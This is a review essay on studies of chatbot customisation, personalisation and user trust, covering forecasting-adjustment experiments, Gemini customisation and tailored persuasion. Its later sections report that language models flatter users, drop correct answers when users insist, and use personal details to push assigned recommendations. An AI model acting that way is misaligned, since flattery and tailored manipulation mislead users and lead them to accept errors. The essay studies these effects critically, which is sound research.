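Participants in these experiments used a tool once, for payment. Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *I wanted it to feel more personal*, used a survey to study people who had made lasting changes to a chatbot for their own purposes, such as saving standing instructions in ChatGPT or building a character on Character.ai. Of the 1,071 people who began the survey, 858 had not clearly made such changes, although all had experience with such systems. After removing people who had misunderstood the question or seemed to have used AI to answer, the researchers analysed written responses from 169.

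| Reason for customising | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| More useful and efficient help | 83% |
| Emotional support or companionship | 40% |
| Trust and reliability | 24% |
| More pushback | 19% |
| A more humanlike or more tool-like manner | 14% |
| Creativity or play | 14% |
| An extension of oneself | 10% |

Most participants gave several reasons for customising their chatbot, and practical help was by far the most common. This suggests that Marathe and Sundar's question about control and identity leaves out the simplest motive, which is wanting better answers with less repetition. A few participants explicitly linked customisation to identity and wanted the chatbot to be an extension of themselves, including one who said that using it felt like a conversation in their own head. Another participant made the chatbot colder and less like a friend in order to feel "a bit more in control".

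People also disagreed about whether the AI should help customise itself. In 55% of cases the user worked alone, in 41% the AI took part, and the researchers could not classify the remaining 4%. Some of those who worked alone wanted to keep their authority over the result or to keep the AI's biases out of it. Others thought it made no sense to consult a machine that has no opinions, or had never thought of asking. Those who involved the AI mostly treated it as an expert on prompts, asking it to review their instructions and suggest improvements. A few treated it as a partner, and one explained that "this is a relationship, not a dictator ship".

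The 41% are hard to classify under the agency model because when a chatbot drafts the instructions for its own behaviour and the user approves them, both are sources. Even people who write instructions without the chatbot's help are influenced by its replies, since about 70% of participants changed their instructions after trying them out.

Many participants felt that the customised chatbot was theirs. They said they had built it, and some felt a duty to maintain it or keep using it. One compared the pride of watching it work to the pride of watching one's children do well at school. Skjuve and colleagues also cite an experiment by Song and colleagues in which people who had customised an AI felt more ownership of it and forgave its failures more readily.

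A significant group of users did not become attached to their chatbots, even after customising them thoroughly. To them, customising made a tool more convenient without changing what it was. One said that beneath whatever shell they had created, "it's the same entity/system".

The survey cannot show how common these attitudes are among chatbot users, or whether customising caused them, because everyone in it had already chosen to customise and there was no comparison group. Some questions also invited positive answers by asking what was best about being able to customise an AI and what it meant to have one "that you can shape or make your own". Some people still insisted that it was only a tool, although the questions did little to encourage that answer.

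### Whether the control is real

Skjuve and colleagues interpret these answers through AI individualism, the idea that people increasingly get advice, support and company from AI that they have tailored to themselves. *AI Individualism*, the paper that introduced the term, builds on the sociologist Barry Wellman's idea of networked individualism. Wellman argued that the internet freed people from depending on a close-knit local community by letting them assemble their own networks of contacts. Chatbots extend this freedom because they are available at any hour and let users choose how the chatbot behaves.

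The trend was at an early stage when *Emerging AI individualism* surveyed 166 Norwegian high school students. Most of them did not yet use such systems regularly.

Skjuve and colleagues also warn of *pseudo-autonomy*, in which people feel that they shape an AI while the company behind it still controls much of what matters, including what the model can do, which topics it refuses and which hidden instructions it follows. Users may not be able to tell which behaviour comes from their own settings and which was there from the start. In a University of Oslo article, Petter Bae Brandtzaeg, who co-wrote the survey, applies the idea to chatbots in general, which he says can create "a pseudo-autonomy through pseudo-dialogue".

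Users cannot change a model's training data through its settings. In AlphaGalileo's *We All Become Partners with AI, Whether We Want to or Not*, Brandtzaeg's group estimates that as little as 0.1% of the material in models like ChatGPT is Norwegian. A user in Oslo can ask for dryly humorous replies in Norwegian, but she will still get answers drawn mostly from American sources, which Brandtzaeg thinks could affect her values and decisions.

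Users still have some control when a company limits what they can change, and they are under no illusion as long as they know that the company sets those limits. Participants who told a chatbot to challenge weak arguments may have got more useful criticism, even though a company decided how far it could go. Some also knew that their influence was limited. One tried to stop a chatbot from agreeing with everything and reported that it was "quite resistant to my instructions".

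Showing pseudo-autonomy therefore requires evidence that people believe they control more than they do. The survey does not provide this evidence, because the researchers neither asked participants which behaviour they thought they controlled nor tested what their settings changed. They say only that customisation may foster pseudo-autonomy.

Both measurements are possible. Suppose the analyst saves two instructions, "write formally" and "never invent a figure", and predicts what each will do. An experimenter then runs the same 100 requests with and without the instructions and counts the results.

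| | Without the instructions | Her prediction | With the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts in a formal style | 40 | 95 | 94 |
| Drafts with an invented figure | 20 | 0 | 16 |

In this made-up case, she has real control over style and judges it well. She also has some control over whether the system invents figures, but much less than she thinks. Her autonomy is not false as a whole, because the style setting works, but that does not excuse her mistake about the figures.

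A user who knows exactly what each setting does could still object that a few companies decide which settings exist, or that everyone's customised assistant rests on the same few models. *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* (Brandtzaeg, 2026) disputes the vision of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that each person will have a personal AI agent that understands their goals and protects their interests. Better settings would give the analyst more say over her own chatbot, but neither she nor the tenants in her report would gain any say over the underlying model.

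## Whether control over a system raises trust in it

The housing analyst may be wrong about what her chatbot's settings do and still judge its figures sensibly. A false sense of control leads to overtrust only if control raises trust or reliance. The best-known evidence that it does comes from research that aimed to get people to rely more on statistical forecasting algorithms.

### Forecasts that people could adjust

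People often abandon a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when its mistakes are smaller than their own. Psychologists call this *algorithm aversion*. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested whether a little control would reduce it. Participants used nine facts about each of 20 American high school students to predict how the students had ranked on a maths test, and earned a bonus for accurate forecasts. Before starting, most participants chose between using their own forecasts and using those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

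The first study had 288 participants and the second had 816. The table shows how many chose the model, depending on how far they could change its forecasts.

| Permitted change | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | – |

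People were much more willing to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts, but the size of the permitted adjustment made no detectable difference. Adjusting forecasts by two percentiles could improve the results only slightly. Someone who moved every forecast two percentiles in the right direction would cut the average error from 17.5 to 15.5 at best, and the second study paid the same 20-cent bonus for either average error. The greater willingness to use an adjustable model looks like an illusion of control, but the studies did not measure how much control people felt. Participants may instead have disliked giving up every decision in advance.

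People were right to rely on the model more, because it forecast better than most people did. Those who could adjust it made smaller errors and earned more. Dietvorst and colleagues had found a way to correct underreliance, but the same method could do harm by increasing reliance on a system that performs worse than its users.

People may also use an algorithm more without trusting it more. In the first two studies, people who could adjust the model's forecasts were not notably more confident in it than people who could not. Someone who expects the model to be badly wrong about three of 20 students can choose it, change those three forecasts and accept the other 17, without thinking any better of it. In a further experiment, letting people adjust forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share choosing the algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and it also raised the share choosing another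 person's forecasts, from 21% to 41%.

A third study, with 818 people, did find a change in trust. Participants made ten forecasts, either using the model's numbers unchanged or adjusting them, and then learned how large their errors had been. Those who had adjusted the numbers were more confident in the model, relative to their confidence in themselves, than the other group was. For the next ten forecasts, 30% of those who had adjusted the numbers chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of the other group.

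Control may not be the whole reason that people who made adjustments respected the model more. They may also have learned from making them that their changes did not help much. People who had to use the model unchanged made no forecasts of their own, so they learned nothing about their own ability.

### Later experiments on adjustment

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, found the same effect with a different task. Their 280 participants predicted hourly bike rentals with help from a model that was off by about 80 bikes on average. When people could adjust its predictions by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose to use the model, compared with 51.1% when they could not. Some participants also saw charts of how the model used the weather, the time of day and other information. Seeing the charts seems to have mattered much less than being able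 to adjust the predictions, since 63.9% chose the model with the charts and 60.2% without them.

As in the earlier studies, people predicted better when they could adjust the model, mainly because more of them used it. But their adjustments did not improve its predictions on average. People who saw every prediction and could change it freely were off by 100 bikes, more than the model's usual error.

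In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave 292 people the student forecasting task and a choice between recommendations from an algorithm and from another person. Participants knew that both were equally accurate on average. When they had to accept the recommendation unchanged, they chose the algorithm 66% of the time. Being able to adjust the recommendation raised this share by 7 percentage points and raised participants' confidence in the forecasts they submitted from 41 to 48 out of 100.

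That extra confidence was unjustified, because the adjustments made the forecasts less accurate. People were least likely to change the recommendations with the largest errors, and when they did, they made smaller changes. This was probably because they had no way to find the errors they were free to correct, not because they were careless. In this task, a large error usually means that a student did much better or worse than the profile suggests, and participants had only the profile to go on and received no feedback during the experiment.

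People who have the final say can still be swayed by bad advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, by Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), participants made the final judgements about defendants in simulated criminal cases, with support from a supposed AI system. Incorrect support affected their judgements.

### Customising Gemini's answers

Users of a forecasting model can accept or adjust the one number it produces. Chatbot users more often change the form of an answer, for example by asking for a shorter one. *Unveiling the Nature of Generative AI Customization*, a study by Lee, Hua and Alayoubi, students supervised by S. Shyam Sundar, tested whether this kind of control makes people less careful. In the study, 194 people asked Google's Gemini four prepared questions on controversial health topics. The students told one group to customise the answers and another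 to feel free to explore the customisation options. A third group did not customise.

*Shorter and Simpler* (2025) tested one way that control might lead to overtrust. The researchers predicted that customising Gemini would make people feel more in control, which would make Gemini seem more credible and so weaken their intention to check the facts. Customising did make people feel more in control, and those who felt more in control were also more satisfied and found Gemini more credible. But people who found Gemini more credible did not intend to check less, and people who felt more in control intended to check more.

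Suppose, using invented numbers, that customising raises felt control by 0.5 points, each point of control raises credibility by 0.4, and each point of credibility lowers the intention to check by 0.3. Customising would then lower that intention by 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06 points. This prediction failed in the experiment because credibility did not lower the intention to check. If each point of felt control also directly raises the intention to check by 0.3, customising raises it by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 points, which is more than the predicted loss of 0.06.

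These results count against the idea that control leads simply to overtrust, because a person can think better of a system and also feel more responsible for verifying what it produces. Lee and colleagues describe the sense of control as empowering users to check. Pierce and colleagues' theory of ownership gives a similar reason to expect owners to take more care.

Participants in the experiment reported only whether they intended to check, and they might not have followed through, since looking up four medical claims can take half an hour. The researchers also chose topics that would make people suspect misinformation, so participants may have thought that they were supposed to say they would check. Felt control was measured rather than assigned, so its link with intending to check may not be causal.

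A stronger test would include a false claim in one of the four answers, then record who opened a source and who still believed the claim afterwards. This would also show whether people check the answers that need checking, since someone could put effort into verifying the three correct answers and still miss the error by skipping the fourth.

Customising a system does not always change people's opinions of it or their behaviour. *Customizability in Conversational Agents and Their Impact on Health Engagement (Stage 2)* (2024) reports that customising a health agent affected neither people's experience of it nor their compliance, but people who *perceived* the agent as more customisable found it more likeable and useful. Perceived customisability may have made them like the agent more, or those who already liked it may have rated it higher on everything.

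### Personality sliders and partisan commentary

A chatbot's personality has less to do with its accuracy than the length of its answers does. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot with sliders for eight traits, including decency, vibrancy and subservience. Sixty people talked with it about a stressful deadline, a nightmare and a difficult team project. They set all eight sliders before each conversation and could change one slider after each reply.

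Participants' trust in AI in general averaged 3.57 out of 5 at the start of the study, and their trust in this chatbot averaged 3.85 at the end. The difference of 0.28 points (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.40) is statistically reliable and about half a standard deviation, but it does not show that the sliders raised trust.

No group used the same chatbot without sliders, so people might have rated it just as highly with its personality fixed. The two scores are also about different things. The first is about "AI in general", which may bring to mind face recognition or a bad customer service bot, while the second is about a polite assistant that participants had just used for most of an hour. The tasks also contained few facts to get wrong. One conversation was about a dream of being chased by a giant talking sandwich, where trusting the chatbot mostly means finding it supportive.

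Kim's dissertation, *AI Sports Commentators as Effective Contextual Advertising Agents*, gives stronger evidence that customising raises trust, because it compared people who customised with people who did not. The 197 participants watched tennis highlights with AI commentary that was either neutral or slanted towards one player, Taylor Fritz. When Fritz hit a trick shot out, the neutral commentary reported the miss, while the slanted commentary added that it didn't matter.

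Slanted commentary lowered trust, while customising the commentator raised it by giving people a greater sense of agency. Customising had the larger effect, so people who had customised the commentator trusted the slanted version more than people who had not customised it trusted the neutral one.

This resembles overtrust but does not prove it. A fan who asks for a partisan commentator and gets one has reason to feel well served. The fan's trust would be too high if they also came to believe that Fritz had played better than he did. An experimenter could test this by asking viewers about the match. The same question would arise if the analyst asked a chatbot to write as an advocate for tenants. She might reasonably trust it to make the best case for them, but not to give her a balanced account of why arrears had risen.

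### Training an AI and correcting its mistakes

People can also influence how a system performs its task. In *Positive Interactions with Intelligent Technology through Psychological Ownership*, participants trained an AI to play the video game Tetris by giving it input on each trial. Their trust rose more if they had been more satisfied during the training or if they preferred the AI they had trained to a ready-made one. It did not rise more if the finished AI played better.

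Well-calibrated trust should depend on how well the AI plays. Suppose one user has a pleasant session and ends up with an AI that clears 10 lines, while another has an irritating session and ends up with one that clears 40. If satisfaction determines trust, the first user will trust their AI more than the second does, even though it plays worse. But if all the trained AIs played about equally well, performance could not have predicted trust much, even if people had judged it carefully. An experimenter could find out whether performance affects trust by secretly giving some participants a much better or worse AI after the same training.

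Training a system can also draw attention to its mistakes. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan's *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026) builds on their earlier experiment, in which people reviewed a system that detected faces in photographs. Those who had to correct its errors trusted it less and underestimated its accuracy, even when it improved. The researchers suggest that people remember errors better after spending time fixing them.

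The new work includes an expanded version of that experiment, with 107 people. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also deleted false boxes and drew boxes around faces the system had missed. Separately, some believed the system was learning from their feedback, but it never changed and was right 80% of the time in all three rounds.

Compared with people who only marked results, people who drew and deleted boxes thought the system had changed for the worse. But their trust was not reliably lower, and the difference in their estimates of its accuracy was just short of statistical significance. The paper's summary describes a loss of trust, which is a stronger claim than these results support. About half of the design reused data from the earlier experiment, so the new result is not an independent confirmation. Believing that the system was learning had no detectable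 effect on any measure.

Honeycutt and colleagues then ran two experiments with a system that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and highlighted the five words that had most influenced its choice. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the system's choice and rated the words, and some did both and also picked better words. There is a right answer to whether a passage is about history, but the choice of the five words that best show it is partly a matter of opinion.

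The type of feedback had no detectable effect on trust or perceived accuracy in two experiments, one with 144 people and the other with 94. In both, people thought the system became more accurate over time, although it did not. Control cannot explain this, because people who gave no feedback thought so too.

The researchers conclude that giving feedback harms people's view of a system when they are fixing obvious errors, but not when the feedback involves opinion. They may be right, but the face and text tasks differed in other ways. For example, people can spot a missed face at a glance but have to read a passage to see that it was misclassified. An experimenter could isolate the role of opinion by having everyone review the same passages, with half correcting the topic and half choosing the words.

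For the analyst, correcting a wrong figure is like redrawing a box around a face, and an hour of it might lower her trust in the chatbot, perhaps by too much. Her trust would probably stay the same after an hour of rewording paragraphs, which is like choosing the words, even if several of the figures were wrong.

### Forgiving an AI's errors

Control could also change how people react when they do notice an error. *Exploring the Impact of User-Participated Customization in Experiencing Chatbot Failure* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2024) examined how people react when a chatbot fails. Skjuve and colleagues report that people in that study who had customised the chatbot were more forgiving.

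It is sensible for users to forgive some mistakes. A chatbot that gets 80% of its answers right has a 67% chance of making at least one mistake in five answers (1 − 0.8⁵), so a user who gives up at the first mistake will usually do so within five answers. Dietvorst and colleagues wanted to prevent this overreaction. Forgiveness becomes overtrust when the user keeps expecting the next answer to be right despite a growing number of errors.

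People can also keep using a system they don't trust much. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an interview study, found that even serious errors did little to change how people used AI if they felt it had increased what they could do. One small-business owner had a chatbot prepare an investor presentation on a short deadline, and the result almost embarrassed her in front of the investors. She valued AI anyway, because she felt it had raised her from 60% of her potential to over 80%. A medical student laughed off bad investment advice he or she had received, saying "It isn't supposed to be reliable."

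The student's trust seems low and possibly well calibrated, while the business owner's is harder to judge. Both might still score high on a measure of forgiveness. The interviews also can't show that a sense of agency made people tolerant of errors, because someone who gave up on AI after a serious error would be unlikely to say that AI had increased their agency.

Users who have customised a chatbot might also forgive its mistakes because they blame their own settings, just as people with sham controls over a social media feed tended to blame themselves. After a failure, researchers could ask users whose fault it was and how many of the next 20 answers they expect to be right. The second question would help researchers tell whether users who excuse a mistake have still learned from it.

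### When control reveals errors

People learn about a system's accuracy from using a control only if what they see afterwards depends on that accuracy. Suppose the analyst thinks it equally likely that her chatbot gets 95% or 80% of figures right. She checks five figures against their sources and finds one error. The chance of exactly one error is about 20% if the chatbot is 95% accurate and 41% if it is 80% accurate. She should now think there is about a 67% chance that the chatbot is 80% accurate, since 0.41/(0.41 + 0.20) is about 0.67. If all five figures had been right, she should have lowered that probability from 50% to about 30%.

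If she had asked the chatbot to change the tone of five paragraphs instead, it would have done so at either level of accuracy, so her estimate should stay at 50%. If she trusts the figures more because the chatbot did as she asked, her control has reassured her without giving her any evidence that they are accurate.

The same kind of control can help users judge a system in one setting but only reassure them in another. Sele and Chugunova's participants could change any forecast but never learned which changes had helped, so their extra confidence had no basis. In Dietvorst and colleagues' third study, people who adjusted the model learned how far off their forecasts had been before choosing again. Feedback mattered more for calibration than being allowed to make adjustments.

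People can still misread good information. Those who corrected the boxes a system drew around faces saw every error, yet they thought the system had got worse when its accuracy had stayed the same. A running count of right and wrong results might have corrected this impression by recording the correct results that were easy to forget.

Trust also depends on which outputs people choose to inspect. If the analyst checks only the figures that look odd, she will find a higher error rate than the chatbot's average and may conclude it is worse than it is. She will also miss the errors that look plausible, which are the ones most likely to reach her director. Checking a few figures at random would give her a fairer estimate of how often the chatbot is wrong, and if she found errors, she would know she had to check the rest.

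## Whether personalised answers lead to overreliance

Personalisation can make a whole report feel familiar, and if the housing analyst checks only the figures that look odd, she may then check fewer of them. A chatbot that has stored details about her charity, its tenants and her director's dislike of long tables can produce a draft that reads as if a colleague had written it, though its figures are no more accurate than they would be without those details.

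Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, explain how tailoring might make people rely on a chatbot. A message that refers to the reader's own life feels relevant and familiar, and people tend to treat familiarity as a sign that a source is trustworthy. With the steps that would turn reliance into overreliance, the suspected path looks like this:

1. The answer seems made for the user.
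2. It feels relevant and familiar.
3. The user trusts the system more.
4. The user checks less.
5. The user accepts more wrong answers.

Relevance could also make people more careful. Yazan and colleagues use the *elaboration likelihood model*, a theory of persuasion in which people judge a message either by thinking about its arguments or by surface cues such as who sent it, and think harder about messages that concern them. An analyst who sees her own tenants in a report might spot a wrong figure that she would have missed in a generic report.

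### Real tailoring and claims of tailoring

A system can tailor an answer without the user noticing, or claim to have tailored one when it has not. Yazan and colleagues use a classification by Hawkins and colleagues that helps distinguish these cases. *Contextualisation* places a message in a context meaningful to the recipient, such as their job. *Raising the expectation of customisation* means telling recipients that a message is for them, which a company can do without changing the message.

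| | User thinks it is tailored | User doesn't think so |
|---|---|---|
| **Tailored** | A chatbot says it is using saved notes about the user, and does | Brandt and Wang's chatbot secretly adapted its style |
| **Not tailored** | Draxler and colleagues' participants received stock postcards "in their own style" | An ordinary generic answer |

Personalisation is suspected of causing overreliance through what the user believes, so a false claim that answers are tailored should be enough to cause it. A few experiments have tested false claims. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) describes one by Denisova and Cairns, in which players enjoyed a game more when they expected its AI to adapt to them, although it did not. In Draxler and colleagues' small experiment, people did not feel detectably less ownership of the stock postcards than of postcards that really imitated their writing.

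*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) compares belief in AI predictions with belief in astrology. People who received fictitious predictions about themselves found the positive ones more valid, personalised, reliable and useful than the negative ones. This suggests that the first step of the path can also happen in reverse, with people judging an answer to be personal because they like what it says.

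Surveys of personalisation and trust are hard to interpret. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who used language models for emotional support. Those who found the model more personalised also trusted it more. Personalisation may have raised their trust, or people who had enjoyed comforting conversations may have rated both highly.

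These studies measured people's experiences and opinions, but not whether they accepted wrong answers. *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025) used a design that would suit such a test. In one condition, the AI worked from a partly random profile, so its answers could look personal without fitting the person. An experimenter could plant errors in answers based on true profiles, partly random profiles and no profile, then count how many errors people accepted in each case. If people accepted as many errors with a partly random profile as with a true one, and more than with no profile, this would suggest that answers only need to look personal to increase overreliance.

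### Highlights that steer the AI

The results most often in line with the worry about personalisation come from *AI Personalization Paradox* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 46 people read two newspaper articles with opposing views on a topic such as vaping, highlighted whatever seemed important, and wrote an essay with suggestions from GPT-4.1. For 24 of them, the AI drew only on the passages they had highlighted, while for the other 22 it drew on the full articles. Everyone knew which material the AI would use.

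| Average | AI used full articles | AI used highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Passages highlighted | 7.2 | 23.0 |
| Share of the articles highlighted | 5% | 45% |
| Minutes spent reading | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| Share of AI suggestions accepted | 31% | 49% |
| Edits while writing | 1,847 | 588 |
| Share of the essay that was unchanged AI text | 71% | 92% |
| Autonomy (1–7) | 5.38 | 4.39 |
| Ownership (1–7) | 4.80 | 3.72 |

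People whose highlights steered the AI did more while reading but less while writing, and felt less ownership of the essay. Qin and colleagues call this a paradox, because designers often recommend personalisation to protect writers' sense of ownership. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, for instance, people felt somewhat more ownership of apps built from their own answers.

The researchers think people began highlighting to "feed the AI" rather than to understand the articles. Their correlations fit this explanation. When the AI used the highlights, people who highlighted more of the text accepted a larger share of suggestions (a correlation of 0.51) and felt less ownership (−0.45). When it used the full articles, people who highlighted more made more edits (0.47).

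Trust does not seem to explain the result. The two groups did not differ reliably in how they rated the AI's performance, including its trustworthiness, or in how well they thought its output matched their ideas. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The groups also revised a similar share of the AI text they accepted, so the drop in edits probably came mostly from people typing less of their own text.

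It is also unclear whether anyone relied on the AI too much. Qin and colleagues measured reliance as the share of the essay that came unchanged from the AI, but a writer may keep a sentence because it is accurate and says what she means. To show overreliance, they would have needed to count the errors that people left in.

Choosing passages for an AI is also as much customisation as personalisation, because the user does the selecting. Users don't do this work when a chatbot tailors its answers from stored conversations, so that kind of tailoring might not change how they read. The study gives better evidence for a narrower risk, that people who have put their effort into supplying an AI with material may feel that the writing is the AI's job.

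### A familiar logo on the same model

An organisation can make a chatbot feel familiar without tailoring it to individual users. Hannig and colleagues surveyed students and staff at a German university that offered its own branded chatbot, which ran GPT-4o by default, the same model ChatGPT used at the time. The main comparison covers 116 people who regularly used both chatbots.

| Average rating (1–5) | University chatbot | ChatGPT |
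|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 |
| Noticed made-up or incorrect content | 3.23 | 3.85 |
| Privacy concerns | 2.38 | 3.61 |
| Caution about errors | 4.18 | 4.13 |

People trusted the university's chatbot more (d = 0.73) and reported noticing fewer hallucinations (plausible but false output). To check whether it made fewer errors, the researchers ran two benchmarks. On 50 questions from TruthfulQA, which are designed to elicit popular misconceptions, the university chatbot gave 25 false answers and ChatGPT gave 19. On 10,000 examples from HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise false answers, the university chatbot was right 71.9% of the time and ChatGPT 70.1%.

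Hannig and colleagues suggest that users may be overtrusting the university's chatbot. The benchmarks give no sign that it was more truthful than ChatGPT, but they don't show that it was less truthful either, since a gap of six answers in 50 could easily be chance. People were also more likely to use ChatGPT to search for information (two-thirds did, compared with about half for the university chatbot), and false facts are more likely to come up in searches than in requests to polish a paragraph.

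Some of the extra trust was reasonable. The trust questions covered the provider's intentions as well as the system's ability, and the university did protect privacy better by keeping conversations out of model training. The chatbots also differed in their warnings as well as their logos. ChatGPT showed a permanent warning that it could make mistakes, while the university's chatbot showed one only on the login page.

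When the researchers compared 70 people who used only the university's chatbot with 217 who used only ChatGPT, the difference in trust also disappeared, but the difference in noticed hallucinations remained. Perhaps the branding affects trust mainly among people who can compare both systems. In the main comparison, people reported being equally cautious with both systems, although the questions did not measure caution very consistently. So the study links a familiar setting to trust in one group of users, but does not show that this trust led them to check less.

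### Tailored arguments against the experts

*Personalized to Persuade* directly varied personalisation. Its 407 British participants read about Harborview, an invented city planning a flood barrier, where experts recommended setting money aside for risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards, they answered both questions again.

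The assistant gave every participant the same arguments. For half of them, it explained the arguments through analogies to their job, studies or hobbies, and told them it was doing so. Separately, its tone was either neutral or warm, and the warm version used praise and emojis.

The plain, neutral assistant lowered confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring alone and warmth alone each made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. People noticed the tailoring, but it did not measurably change their trust.

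In every condition, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Neither tailoring nor warmth made a detectable difference. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget switched to approval. Tailoring may still have had a small effect, since a shift in confidence of a few points may not be enough to change a yes-or-no decision.

This counts against the idea that people must feel an answer is theirs before they follow it. But the experts' budget was a matter of opinion and nobody had the right answer, so the switching isn't overreliance. It may not show a preference for AI over experts either, because the assistant spoke last, the experts could not reply, and no group decided a second time without talking to the assistant.

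The plain assistant had a large effect, which also shows why experiments on personalisation need one for comparison. Yazan and colleagues describe political persuasion experiments by Lin and colleagues in which personalisation first appeared to be the most effective strategy. When the researchers added a group that received untailored answers, they found no significant difference.

### Tailored arguments about one's own money

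Tailoring did change decisions in an experiment on investment advice. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, point to a personal finance feature that ChatGPT introduced in June 2026. OpenAI illustrated it with two answers to the same request about saving money. Both recommended spending less and automating savings, but one referred to the user's location and salary. The researchers wanted to know whether such tailoring can change what people do when the recommendation stays the same.

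In one experiment, 240 people ranked three drug company stocks, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The stocks were about equally good as long-term investments, and the experimenters assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings to argue for. For half the participants, the AI adapted how it framed its arguments and what it emphasised to their values and personal circumstances. Separately, for half of all participants, it matched its manner of speaking to their personality.

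When the AI tailored its arguments, 59.2% of people reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not. Tailoring also roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). Matching people's personality had no reliable effect on rankings.

Trust again did not explain the change. People who heard tailored arguments did not find the AI detectably more trustworthy, correct, intelligent or likeable, but they noticed the tailoring and said the AI had influenced them more. A company testing this feature with a trust questionnaire would have concluded that it had no effect.

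The two experiments may disagree because they tailored different things. Explaining a flood budget to a nurse through hospital triage tells her nothing new about the budget, and Yazan and colleagues suggest that such additions may dilute the arguments. But someone close to retirement has reason to care about a stock's stability, so an argument that stresses it is relevant to her choice. The outcome measures also differed, since people could partly adjust a ranking but could only approve or reject the budget.

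If that explanation is right, some of the influence in Rahman and colleagues' experiment was legitimate, because a good human adviser also stresses whatever matters most to the client. But the AI argued for a ranking that the experimenters had assigned without regard to the participant. If they had told it to favour a different stock, it would have used the same personal details to argue for that one.

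Evidence from politics suggests that such effects are often small. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Hackenburg and colleagues in which tailoring arguments to people's backgrounds or initial opinions mattered less than the model's size, its later training and the rhetorical strategy it used. A fluent generic argument might therefore sway the analyst more than one that mentions her charity.

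### Memory and repeated use

Studying what happens as a chatbot builds up information about someone requires more than one conversation. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the model received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, another received a summary of the person's answers to a long questionnaire, and a third received neither.

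Repeated use did more than personalisation to change how competent and useful people found the AI and how close they felt to it. A company that gave everyone a chatbot with memory and surveyed them a week later might credit the memory with changes that would have happened anyway. Personalisation did affect how people approached advice and what they shared about themselves, and the two kinds of personalisation had different effects.

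The researchers also tested overreliance by asking participants, after the last session, to think of new uses for a household object while the AI suggested some impossible ones. Participants believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers, so accepting an impossible use seemed likely to cost them money. Akbulut and colleagues do not list greater overreliance among their main findings.

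In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, access to earlier chats did not make an AI measurably more engaging, but Akbulut and colleagues report that it led people to see the AI more as a friend than as a tool. People might then check the AI's answers less if they feel it is rude or unnecessary to verify what a friend tells them, but the trial did not test this.

### Flattery and errors that users already believe

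There is better evidence that flattery encourages dependence, such as the three-week study of an affirming AI by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues, cited by Akbulut and colleagues, found that language models give more flattering advice than people do, and that such advice can make people less willing to act considerately in a conflict.

People do not follow an AI's personal advice blindly, though. Akbulut and colleagues describe an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted moral advice that the AI justified badly.

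Memory and flattery may be connected, because a system that remembers a user's opinions can more easily agree with them. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine language models and found that personalisation made them more emotionally aligned with the user. Its effect on their independence of judgement depended on the model's role.

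One test used law and philosophy questions with correct answers. The researchers recorded each model's answer, then asked again while insisting that a particular wrong answer was right, either with or without a description of the user. Comparing the two versions shows whether information about a user makes a model more likely to abandon a correct answer. The researchers expected this information to matter less here than for open-ended questions.

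Flattery can do harm even if it doesn't make the user more trusting. Suppose the analyst accepts 80% of a chatbot's wrong answers. If 20 answers out of 100 are wrong, she accepts 16 errors. If the chatbot starts agreeing with her mistaken beliefs and its wrong answers rise to 30, she accepts 24, although her rate of overreliance is still 80%.

Measures that count only switches to the AI's answer would miss these extra errors. If the analyst already believes that young tenants cause most of the arrears and the chatbot agrees, she makes no switch to count. Experiments on flattery therefore need to count all the errors in people's final work, including those they believed at the start.

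### Who checks other sources

The path also depends on people checking a chatbot less when they trust it more. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested this by recording which web pages people opened. Each of the 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that gave three correct and three incorrect answers. They could open a web search with a button or use any other source.

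Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on habit. Eighty-two people used ordinary websites, as opposed to AI tools, for all six questions, and 63 used them for none. There was no detectable difference in how often people checked right and wrong answers. This is understandable, since someone who could tell which answers were wrong would have less need to check them.

People with higher trust in chatbots were less likely to open ordinary websites or other AI tools, and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. They did better than less trusting people when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. These effects cancelled out across all the questions, so looking only at overall accuracy would have hidden them.

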